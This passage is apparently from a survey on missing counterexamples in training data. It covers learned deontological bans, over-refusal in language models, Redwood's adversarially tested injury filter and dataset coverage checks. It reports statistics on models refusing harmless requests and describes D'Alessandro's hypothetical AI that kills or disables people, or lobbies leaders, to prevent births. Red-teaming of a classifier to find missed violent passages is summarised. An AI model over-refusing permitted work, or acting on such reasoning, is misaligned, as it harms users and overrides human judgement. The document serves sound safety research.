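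A gap is worse than a low rate of random misses because it lets a whole category through. If the classifier has learned to recognise only murders of adults, any plan to murder a child will pass, so the planner needs to generate only one. An average score could hide the problem, as with rare counterexamples to the snow rule. If one murder in a thousand in the test data had a child victim, the classifier could miss all of those and still have a measured miss rate of only 0.1 per cent.

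Alexander reports an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a language model largely on about 4,300 pieces of fan fiction about a teenage spy, then trained a classifier to detect injuries in the model's continuations of a story. Redwood planned to generate many continuations and keep the one with the lowest violence score. In one early example, which began with a plane dropping a nuclear bomb, the only continuation that scored below the limit of 0.8 per cent was an author's note, which contained no violence but abandoned the story.

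Redwood then paid people to find violent passages with low scores and retrained the classifier on about 6,000 of them. The average time needed to find another such passage rose from 13 minutes to 26. The retrained classifier still gave a violence score of 0.1 per cent or less to some passages in which a character's eyes or knees exploded between a gentle opening and a burst of unrelated text. The searchers had tools to help them find mistakes. An ordinary planner would not look for mistakes deliberately, but it could examine far more candidates.

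Weighing outcomes also requires learned concepts, which is the main objection to singling out deontological systems. To compare two plans, a system may need to estimate how many people each would kill. If its concept of a person excludes children, it won't count their deaths, and a plan that kills them may get the highest score. Searching through many plans makes this error worse too, because the system has likely overestimated the value of the plan it scores highest. Missing positives are therefore a problem for both kinds of system. The argument that deontological systems are affected more is convincing only for acts that the classifier wrongly labels as forbidden.

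An absolute ban may limit the damage when a system's estimates of value are wrong. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that an AI that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a case where people would want this. For example, suppose there is a one in a million chance that people would want the killing and a one in a thousand chance that the AI's goals are faulty enough for it to recommend the killing. If the AI recommends it, faulty goals are about a thousand times more likely to be the reason. It then makes sense to block the killing even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the goals.

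Barrington's argument requires a well-specified ban, because an AI forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they killed themselves. The ban also adds less protection if it shares concepts with the rest of the system. If the ban and the estimates of value use the same faulty concept of a person, they will fail on the same plans.

In one design that Barrington suggests, a maximiser proposes acts that should earn a high reward, and a vetoer blocks those with an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn to stop proposing acts that the vetoer would block. But if the vetoer's training data have a gap, the maximiser might learn by the same process to favour forbidden acts that fall within the gap, because the vetoer may fail to block them.

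### Prohibitions under uncertainty

A classifier often outputs a probability, but an absolute ban requires a yes or no answer. Tarsney considers and rejects three simple ways to resolve this. Banning every act that might violate a duty would forbid almost everything, while banning only acts certain to violate one would forbid almost nothing. Banning acts that in fact violate a duty gives no usable guidance to someone who does not know the facts. The usual alternative is to ban an act if its probability of violating a duty exceeds some limit.

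Tarsney sets out a problem for such limits that Jackson and Smith raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche that will kill ten people. A person with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it, but does not know whether either skier intends to kill. The moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to save others but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person.

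Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 3 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is then within the limit. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9 per cent, so shooting both exceeds the limit. The theory appears to require each shot but forbid shooting both skiers. Jackson and Smith add a variation in which the person could hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange if shooting both were acceptable with two bullets but not with one.

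Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the threshold view escapes the problem if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces only a 3 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so the combined risk of 5.9 per cent gives neither of them an additional ground for objecting.

Tarsney instead assesses each choice separately. A constraint against lying forbids a lie now even if it would prevent the same person from telling five lies later, so constraints apply to one choice at a time, and the two shots need no further assessment as a pair. Shooting both skiers with one bullet counts as two choices if the person could have shot either one alone. But if the only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, there is one choice, and it exceeds the limit. Tarsney accepts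 that it is very counterintuitive for the permissibility of shooting both skiers to depend on whether the person could have shot only one.

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to derive where the limit should be. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. If there was a promise, keeping it is the best possible outcome and breaking it the worst. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Painting dominates the game if the probability of a promise is at least 50 per cent, because painting is then at least as likely as the game to reach a value of 20 or more. The limit falls to 40 per cent if there is a one in three chance that the game will end in defeat and be worth −10.

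A limit this high may be reasonable for a promise to help with painting, but Tarsney acknowledges that it seems far too lenient for a judge who might punish an innocent person. The derivation gives only a minimum standard, and a deontologist could add stricter ones.

In a different decision model, from Barrington, the system calculates each act's expected duty violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n, and chooses an act with the smallest rounded violation. If several acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value. The table below applies this model with n set to 0.1 and the killing of one innocent person counted as a violation of 1.

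| Act | Expected violation | Rounded violation |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one skier | 0.03 | 0 |
| Shoot both skiers with one bullet | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Take a one in a million risk of killing one person | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Take a one in a million risk of killing a billion people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An act's benefits can justify it if its violation rounds to zero. The last two rows show the model's advantage over a simple limit on probability, which would treat both risks as negligible. The model can also choose when every available act carries a serious risk. D'Alessandro points out that a simple limit gives no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction if the probability of each exceeds the limit, whereas Barrington's model would choose the thousand deaths.

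Rounding does not by itself solve the problem of the skiers, because the risk from each of two separate shots would round to zero, while the risk from one bullet through both skiers would not. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. A system that did this would need a record of its earlier risks, and the first shot could make the second impermissible.

The model also has a consequence that many decision theorists would reject. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her but save many other people. If it is not, firing will only frighten her. If a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should fire. But if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, the ban would forbid firing, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason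 to fire. Barrington considers this result plausible for an absolutist. It means that a more accurate classifier, which showed Ronnie whether the chamber was loaded, would stop him from firing in either case.

All these proposals rely on the classifier's probabilities, but a gap in the training data can make those probabilities wrong. A classifier that has learned to recognise only murders of adults might give a plan to kill a child a 0.1 per cent probability of being murder. The plan would then pass a 5 per cent limit, and its probability would round to zero in Barrington's model. Redwood's classifier gave similarly low scores to plainly violent passages. A lower limit might catch some of these errors, but it would also block more permitted acts.

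### Learning duties from cases

Kim and colleagues have people write the moral principles, but other researchers have tried to learn them from cases that people have already judged. In the mid-2000s, Michael and Susan Anderson developed MedEthEx, a program that advised on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons described each case by how far each option satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good.

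This description allowed only 18 distinct cases, and the program learned from four of them. It learned to challenge a patient's refusal if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either harm the patient or seriously reduce the benefit to them. The Andersons reported that ethicists agreed with the rule's answers in the other 14 cases. Four cases were enough because the three duties left few rules to choose between, just as a few well-chosen animals were enough to identify the rule about muzzles.

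The same restriction creates a less visible gap, because two patients with identical scores for the three duties receive the same advice even if one patient's refusal would put other people at risk of infection. More cases described in the same way could not correct this, because the descriptions leave out the risk to others. The Andersons' later program, GenEth, partly addresses the problem. If an ethicist gives conflicting judgements on two cases with the same description, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist can add a feature or a finer scale. But the program can detect the contradiction only if somebody thinks to enter both cases.

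In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any moral principles. The network could classify some new cases, and Guarini concluded that people might also be able to do so without consulting principles. He thought that principles better explained how people revise their earlier judgements. Such revision matters when a kind of case missing from the training data turns up. The descriptions were short and stylised, so the network's success is weak evidence about kinds of killing that they left out.

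Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, ask how many examples of moral behaviour a learner would need. They apply a standard result from learning theory. Let |H| be the number of rules the learner can adopt, ε the largest acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the correct rule is among those the learner can adopt, a sufficient number of examples is

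m ≥ (ln|H| − ln δ) / ε.

For the earlier class of 1,048,575 rules about twenty features, roughly 18,500 examples are enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are a uniform random sample of all possible situations. A collection of recorded cases is very unlikely to be one. If nobody has recorded any cases involving children, the classifier could get every such case wrong. Even with uniform sampling, it could make serious errors in rare situations. Suppose a rule should forbid acts that have ten particular features. Such acts make up less than 0.1 per cent of the possible combinations, so a learned rule could miss nearly all of them and still meet the guarantee.

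Shaw and colleagues recognise that obtaining suitable examples may be harder than writing the moral rules directly. They also propose groups of AI agents that learn from one another's decisions and converge on shared principles. This could remove differences between the agents, but it would not correct an error they had all learned from the same incomplete cases.

### The particularist objection

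Moral particularists doubt that any list of principles can capture moral judgement. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but not if the pleasure comes from watching another person suffer. If a further feature can always reverse how the others count, no finite set of cases can determine the right answer in every new one.

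A learner would then need a labelled example of every combination of features, just as a learner that may adopt any rule does. Real situations are worse, because nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter.

Yet particularists do not deny that people learn to make moral judgements from a limited number of experiences. Dancy suggested that neural networks might help to explain how, which partly motivated Guarini's experiment. The objection is therefore stronger against a fixed list of exceptionless rules than against learning from cases in general. According to Kim and colleagues, particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and a rule-based theory need not apply the same rule to every situation. A learner could still succeed if its inductive bias led it to extend familiar cases as people do, but no one can tell from the cases it has already seen whether it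 will.

### D’Alessandro's argument

D'Alessandro identifies a danger that would remain even if an AI classified every act correctly. He assumes that engineers can give an AI whatever moral principles they choose, and asks whether the AI would then be safe, meaning that it would not unduly harm or endanger people. He concludes that several standard forms of deontology could make a powerful AI dangerous.

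His main argument starts from moderate deontology, which permits a harmful act only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit. The pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains, so having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this conclusion could regard human extinction as desirable.

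This would not necessarily lead the AI to kill anyone. Deontologists usually hold that a ban on killing forbids each agent to kill, rather than requiring them to minimise the number of killings in the world. But the AI might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for instance by having it help them settle other planets. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongdoing, it might kill or disable people first. If it refused to do anything wrong in the process, it might still try to persuade political leaders that people should stop having children.

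D'Alessandro finds related problems in other forms of deontology. Some theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, and nobody can consent to being born. Under others, many deaths are no worse than one. Under one such theory, a lottery weighted by group size would decide whether to save a smaller or a larger group. If the choice were between human extinction and the loss of half the population, the lottery would give extinction a one in three chance.

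Many people would reject the premise that benefits must be dramatically greater than harms, or deny that it applies to creating a new life. D'Alessandro thinks most people who found that their moral theory recommended extinction would begin to doubt the theory, but he worries that an AI might not. He does not claim that deontologists welcome extinction, and he accepts that some forms of deontology may still be useful in less powerful AI systems.

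An absolute ban on killing is one possible remedy, but it brings back the difficulties about risk. Even a ban that worked perfectly would leave the AI free to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro also considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, which might make having children permissible. But the closer the two weights become, the more the theory resembles one that simply weighs outcomes.

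In Alexander's example, adding murders of children to the training data could correct the learned ban. More data would not affect D'Alessandro's argument, because the AI he describes already applies its principles as its designers intended, and they would have to change the principles themselves.

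## Refusal and content rules in language models

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This alone does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further on examples of such requests paired with refusals. They usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and many also use preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between replies. The model then acts as a classifier of requests to refuse and requests to answer. The target concept is a request that the developers' policy forbids.

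Training of this kind minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests).

The error on a request is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. If α is 1, only the refusals count toward the error, so a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly.

Harmless examples rule out that extreme, but they can still leave a gap. Suppose a harmful request asks for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The request also contains harmless wording, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". If every training request with this wording ends in a refusal, the wording predicts refusal as well as the deception does. Without counterexamples, such as requests for help with an honest testimonial video, the model can learn too broad a rule and over-refuse, which means refusing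 harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the testimonial video example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* and call the harmless wording a refusal trigger. To extract triggers, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request around them. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then gave the new request to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it refused. Each trigger is a near miss because it keeps almost everything in the harmful request except the harm.

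The researchers also wrote looser versions of each trigger. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. They tested the triggers and their looser versions on a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little. Before training, the model refused 3.6 per cent of the triggers. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the triggers and 96 per cent of the loosest versions, as expected, since a model that refuses everything fits that data. When the training data also included harmless requests, with α set to 0.2, it refused 71 per cent of the triggers but only 45 per cent of the loosest versions. The model therefore refused harmless requests more often when they more closely resembled harmful ones from training.

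Xue and colleagues next examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a request. They trained Llama 2 on refusals and gave it ordinary requests from a dialogue collection called Koala. For each request, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers with the most similar hidden states, averaging the similarity over the fifteenth and later layers. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered requests were to theirs. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether changing the hidden states would change refusals.

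To fix this, they used the triggers as harmless training examples. They compared 248 examples made this way with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the results for the modified Llama 3.

| Test requests | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
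| Harmless half of JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard prompts from OR-Bench, refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The 248 examples reduced over-refusal far more than the 22,000 did, but let through a few more harmful requests. According to the paper, refusals fell below their original level, but none of these rates fell that far. The comparison probably also exaggerates the practical benefit, since no developer would release a model that refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems.

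A more informative test compared two sets of trigger-based examples, one with the full triggers and one with a detail removed from each. Removing the detail before training raised refusals on Koala from 21 to 55 per cent and lowered the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse from 8 to 3.5 per cent. Making the harmless examples even slightly less similar to the harmful requests made them much less effective against over-refusal. The rates are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

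### The effect of single words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal, using eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They use "fear" to mean a word's effect on refusal.

They took 96 requests and 24 pairs of words, each with a harmful word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each request and recorded the hidden state just before the model began its reply. For request p and word pair w, they subtracted the neutral word's hidden state from the harmful word's and split the difference D into four parts:

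D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w).

Here μ is the average over all requests and pairs, A(p) is the part specific to the request, B(w) is the part specific to the word pair, and I(p, w) is what remains. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, 21 of the 24 harmful words shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction as μ. Adding half of μ to the hidden states of 256 harmless requests, without changing their text, raised refusal by 5.8 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the hidden state directly.

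They then scored 71,583 words by adding each one to 48 harmless requests that the model tended to refuse and measuring how far the hidden state moved along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. "Bomb" scored higher than 97 per cent of words in this test, but higher than only 70 per cent when the requests were harmless ones that the model almost never refused, so a word's effect depends partly on the rest of the request.

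The ten highest-scoring words from the repeated test raised the refusal rate on 20 other harmless requests by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The model may still have been responding to what the requests meant, since a slur or sexual term can change what a request seems to ask for. In 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of the request.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test. The researchers did this for the highest-scoring word in each of about 250 harmless requests from OR-Bench. The refusal rate fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word that scored near zero. But two other language models rated only 33 and 53 per cent of the highest-scoring words' replacements as preserving the request's meaning. Among the replacements that both rated this way, the refusal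 rate still fell by 5 to 20 points. Wording therefore affects refusal separately from meaning, though the effect is probably smaller than the first figures.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their results do not show that the training caused the sensitivity. Xue and colleagues' experiments support that explanation, because the same model refused few of the triggers before training and most of them afterwards.

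### Over-refusal benchmarks

*XSTest* (2023) was the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, many with words that also appear in dangerous requests. It pairs them with unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. One version of Llama 2 output responses calling it not meaningful to ask how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack. The paper attributes such errors to "lexical overfitting", meaning excessive sensitivity to particular words.

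OR-Bench later automatically generated 80,000 prompts. It includes about 1,300 hard prompts that strong models still tended to refuse and 655 harmful ones that they should refuse. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. One would expect this if models relied on features that both kinds of request share.

Recent models do much better than earlier ones on the classic over-refusal tests, with scores close to the maximum. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests before they reached Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent.

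A model can score well on public tests and still over-refuse in specialised fields, where harmless and dangerous requests share more of their vocabulary. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested four models on medical and biological questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 per cent of the text questions. The newer Claude Fable 5 refused enough questions to rank last on several benchmarks, although it ranked first on the questions it answered. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, which suggests that most of those questions were not especially difficult.

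In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) designed prompts to separate the danger of a biological task from the way a user describes it. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set share the same task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. They ran every prompt five times on 19 models. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from less than 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

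The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of accuracy because it rises whether a model refuses more of the dangerous requests or more of the harmless ones. The researchers therefore also used Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the most dangerous proteins minus the rate for ordinary human ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the most dangerous tasks.

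A high J does not show that a model assesses danger correctly. The target's name and description change with its risk, so a model could score well by recognising the names of pathogens. The dangerous prompts also describe legitimate research, and some biologists would want a model to answer them. To check whether models refuse when they clearly should, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 other prompts that asked for harmful results with no legitimate research purpose. Seven models refused these every time, and three refused only 1.3 per cent of the time.

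### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research designed its injury filter to avoid the opposite error, which is letting forbidden content through. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of this early experiment. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, small even compared with most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and estimated whether the fourth introduced an injury.

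The researchers first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10 per cent of which contained a new injury. They counted any passage a labeller was unsure about as containing one. They then collected passages intended to fool the filter, in three rounds, and retrained it after each. People wrote 1,492 passages in the first round, a language model paraphrased these to make 12,514 more in the second, and people using a software tool wrote 4,904 in the third. For every passage they added, the researchers removed one of the originals, so a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

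| | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The failure rate on ordinary passages did not change, but a test of this size was unlikely to show an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. The time needed to find a failure, a more sensitive measure, roughly doubled. Passages that got past the final filter also tended to get past earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures came from old gaps rather than from retraining. The failures that hired searchers found became less severe on average, although Redwood's own staff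 could still find more serious ones.

The low miss rate depended on rejecting about a quarter of harmless passages. A story generator can replace a rejected sentence with another, and readers judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones. But a chatbot with an equally strict threshold would refuse far too many harmless questions, leaving the people who asked them without an answer.

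According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, Redwood thought the method might have worked better with more rounds and smaller batches. Its instructions had also encouraged searchers to submit borderline injuries with very low scores, when obvious injuries that the filter missed would have been more useful.

### Written policies and examples

Redwood's labellers needed an eight-page guide to difficult cases, as well as examples, to learn what counted as an injury. Under the guide, injuries to vampires counted but injuries to zombies did not. The filter was trained only on the resulting labels, not on the guide itself. It would have needed labelled examples of both vampires and zombies to learn the distinction reliably, whereas a person could learn it from one sentence in the guide.

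A language model can read a written policy, so the policy could in principle replace many counterexamples. In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of a safety policy and teaches it to reason about the relevant parts before replying. They reported that the trained models refused fewer harmless requests and better resisted attempts to bypass their refusals. This is direct evidence for written policies, although it comes from the company that developed the models.

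Evidence from system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, is less encouraging. *XSTest* found that they could change how often a model refused, but not consistently enough to ensure safety without over-refusal. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts with five models on 36 of their test prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. The wording of an instruction can therefore greatly change how often some models refuse. These instructions were short, however, and the models had no special training in reasoning about them.

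Training still needs counterexamples when a written rule is used only to score a model's replies. Xue and colleagues also trained the modified Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based check that rewarded it according to whether its replies were harmful. Refusal of OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 17 to 98 per cent when the harmless training requests came from Alpaca, but only to 57 per cent when they were trigger-based. The model did not reason about the rule in this experiment, so the result is not evidence against deliberative alignment.

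A written policy, like a moral prohibition, works only if the model recognises the acts it describes. A model that treats every request about opening a filing cabinet as theft might correct the mistake by reasoning about who owns the documents. Zhang and colleagues' results do not establish whether such reasoning helps, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the five Qwen models among the eight they tested.

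Even a model that applied its policy perfectly could not correct refusals made by a separate filter. In Jordan's test of Opus 5, the input classifier blocked about three-quarters of the hard OR-Bench prompts that went unanswered, so better reasoning by the model could have reduced only the remaining quarter.

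## Checking a dataset for missing counterexamples

People usually discover a gap after a classifier has made a mistake, but several methods search the data for gaps before training. Many of these methods come from software testing and database research, and they start by describing each example with a short list of attributes.

### Counting combinations

Software testers rarely have time to try every combination of settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites studies in which most failures depended on only one or two settings. Tests that include every pair of values should therefore catch most faults.

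The same counting works for training data. A t-way combination gives values to t of the attributes, so "wolf, snow" is a 2-way combination. If U^t is the set of all valid t-way combinations and D^t is the set of those that appear in dataset D, the t-way combinatorial coverage of D is

CC^t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|,

where the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set.

Suppose that the collector of the wolf and husky photographs also records whether each was taken during the day or at night, and that both animals appear at both times. Three attributes with two values each give 12 possible pairs of values from different attributes.

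| | Snow | Grass | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Present | **Missing** | Present | Present |
| Husky | **Missing** | Present | Present | Present |
| Snow | | | Present | Present |
| Grass | | | Present | Present |

The dataset contains 10 of the 12 pairs, so its 2-way coverage is 83 per cent. But the two missing pairs are the counterexamples to the snow rule.

Recording more attributes can raise the score without filling the gap. Ten two-valued attributes give 180 pairs of values, and if only the same two pairs are missing, coverage is 98.9 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues also report the lowest coverage for any pair of attributes, which avoids this problem. Coverage for animal and background stays at 50 per cent, however many other attributes the collector records.

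The check must also treat the label, here the animal, as an attribute. Snow and grass both appear by day and by night, so coverage would be 100 per cent if the check left out the animal. The method in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) includes the label, but some others do not.

### Comparing training data with data from use

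Some valid combinations may never occur where people use the classifier. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore proposed comparing two datasets with each other. If S is the training data and T is a sample from use, their set difference coverage is

SDCC^t(T, S) = |T^t \ S^t| / |T^t|,

where T^t \ S^t is the set of combinations that appear in T but not in S. Despite the name, a high value is bad. A value of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the sample, and 1 means that they contain none.

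If the sample from use contains all 12 pairs, two are missing from the training data and the value is 2/12, or 17 per cent. If huskies in use appear only on grass, the sample contains 11 pairs, one of which is missing from the training data, and the value falls to 1/11, or 9 per cent. The order of the datasets matters because SDCC^t(S, T) measures the share of training combinations absent from use, which is zero in both cases.

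This method works only if the sample of inputs from actual use contains the combinations missing from the dataset. If wolves on grass are rare, a small sample may omit them too, just as a random test set may contain no counterexamples.

### Maximal uncovered patterns

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2019), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to list the missing combinations, which a coverage score does not identify. They describe groups of examples by patterns, which fix the values of some attributes and leave the others open. For example, "wolf, grass, any time" matches every photograph of a wolf on grass. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of examples match it. An uncovered pattern is maximal if leaving open any one of its fixed attributes would make it covered.

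With the day and night attribute added, there are 3^3 = 27 patterns, because each attribute can take either of its values or be left open. If one matching photograph is enough for coverage, six patterns are uncovered: wolves on grass at any time, by day, and at night, and the same three for huskies on snow. Only "wolf, grass, any time" and "husky, snow, any time" are maximal, because leaving the time open in any of the other four still gives an uncovered pattern.

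A program could count the matches for all 27 patterns, but 20 two-valued attributes give about 3.5 billion patterns, which makes this impractical. The researchers' fastest algorithm, DeepDiver, uses the fact that if a pattern is uncovered, every more specific version of it is uncovered too. It starts with all attributes open and fixes one at a time until it reaches an uncovered pattern. It might go from "wolf" to "wolf, night" and then to "wolf, night, grass", which has no matches. It then opens attributes again to find more general uncovered patterns. "Wolf, grass" is still uncovered, but "wolf" and "grass" are each covered, so "wolf, grass" is maximal. DeepDiver can then skip every more general or more specific version of that pattern.

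The number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so no algorithm can guarantee a complete list in polynomial time. In tests on a million Airbnb listings, DeepDiver took less than two minutes with 17 attributes. With the search limited to patterns with at most two fixed values, it handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds. Patterns with few fixed values usually matter most because they describe larger gaps. A sample of 1,000 listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but fewer than 40 of them had only one or two fixed values.

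### Working out what to collect

One new example can fill several gaps. Suppose some of the animals wear collars, but none of those photographed at night do. The dataset then has three gaps: wolves on grass, huskies on snow and collared animals at night. A photograph of a collared wolf on grass at night fills the first and third, and a photograph of a husky on snow fills the second.

Finding the smallest set of additions that would fill a dataset's gaps is NP-hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible, but there is a mathematical limit on how much larger it can be.

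The smallest set of added photos can introduce a new spurious feature. If the only animal wearing a collar at night is a wolf, a collar at night predicts "wolf". Photographing the added husky at night in a collar would avoid this without adding another photo, but the calculation does not require it.

The check also requires deciding how many examples are enough. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from survey statistics of about 30 per group. That may be enough to estimate a group's average but far too few to stop a classifier from using a spurious rule. In Jha and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, accuracy on all kinds of sequence began to rise only after about 2,000 positive counterexamples.

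An expert must also review the list, because some combinations are impossible. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of pregnant men and let the expert write rules that exclude such cases. Core features require similar judgement. If the collector records muzzle length, the check will list short-muzzled wolves as missing. The collector should not try to fill this gap, because it exists only because muzzle length helps distinguish the two animals.

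Missing counterexamples may be common in real data. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) found that 53.9 per cent of the pairs of a class and a visual concept in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, never occurred in the training data. Many of these pairs probably do not occur in nature either, such as red wings on a species that never has them. The count alone does not distinguish these pairs from gaps in the data.

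### Continuous attributes and images

Attributes such as age have no natural categories, so a check that divides people into "young" and "old" might treat people aged 35 and 36 as entirely different. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) uses distance instead. It counts a point as covered if at least k training examples lie within a distance ρ of it. Someone who knows the subject chooses k and ρ.

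For two attributes, they find the uncovered regions with a Voronoi diagram, which divides the plane into cells according to which k examples are nearest. A point in a cell is covered if all k of those examples lie within distance ρ of it. The diagram also gives a quick way to check whether a new input falls in an uncovered region and, if so, warn the user. The exact method becomes impractical with many attributes, so they approximate the regions by random sampling. They also note that an uncovered region may do no harm if it lies far from the boundary between the classes.

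Images have thousands of pixels, and distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how much the content differs. One alternative is to measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent images. Cody and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits. They reduced each compressed image to two numbers, divided the resulting square into 25 regions and treated each image's region as another attribute. The documentation for DataEval, *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, describes software tools that assess the balance, diversity, coverage and completeness of image datasets.

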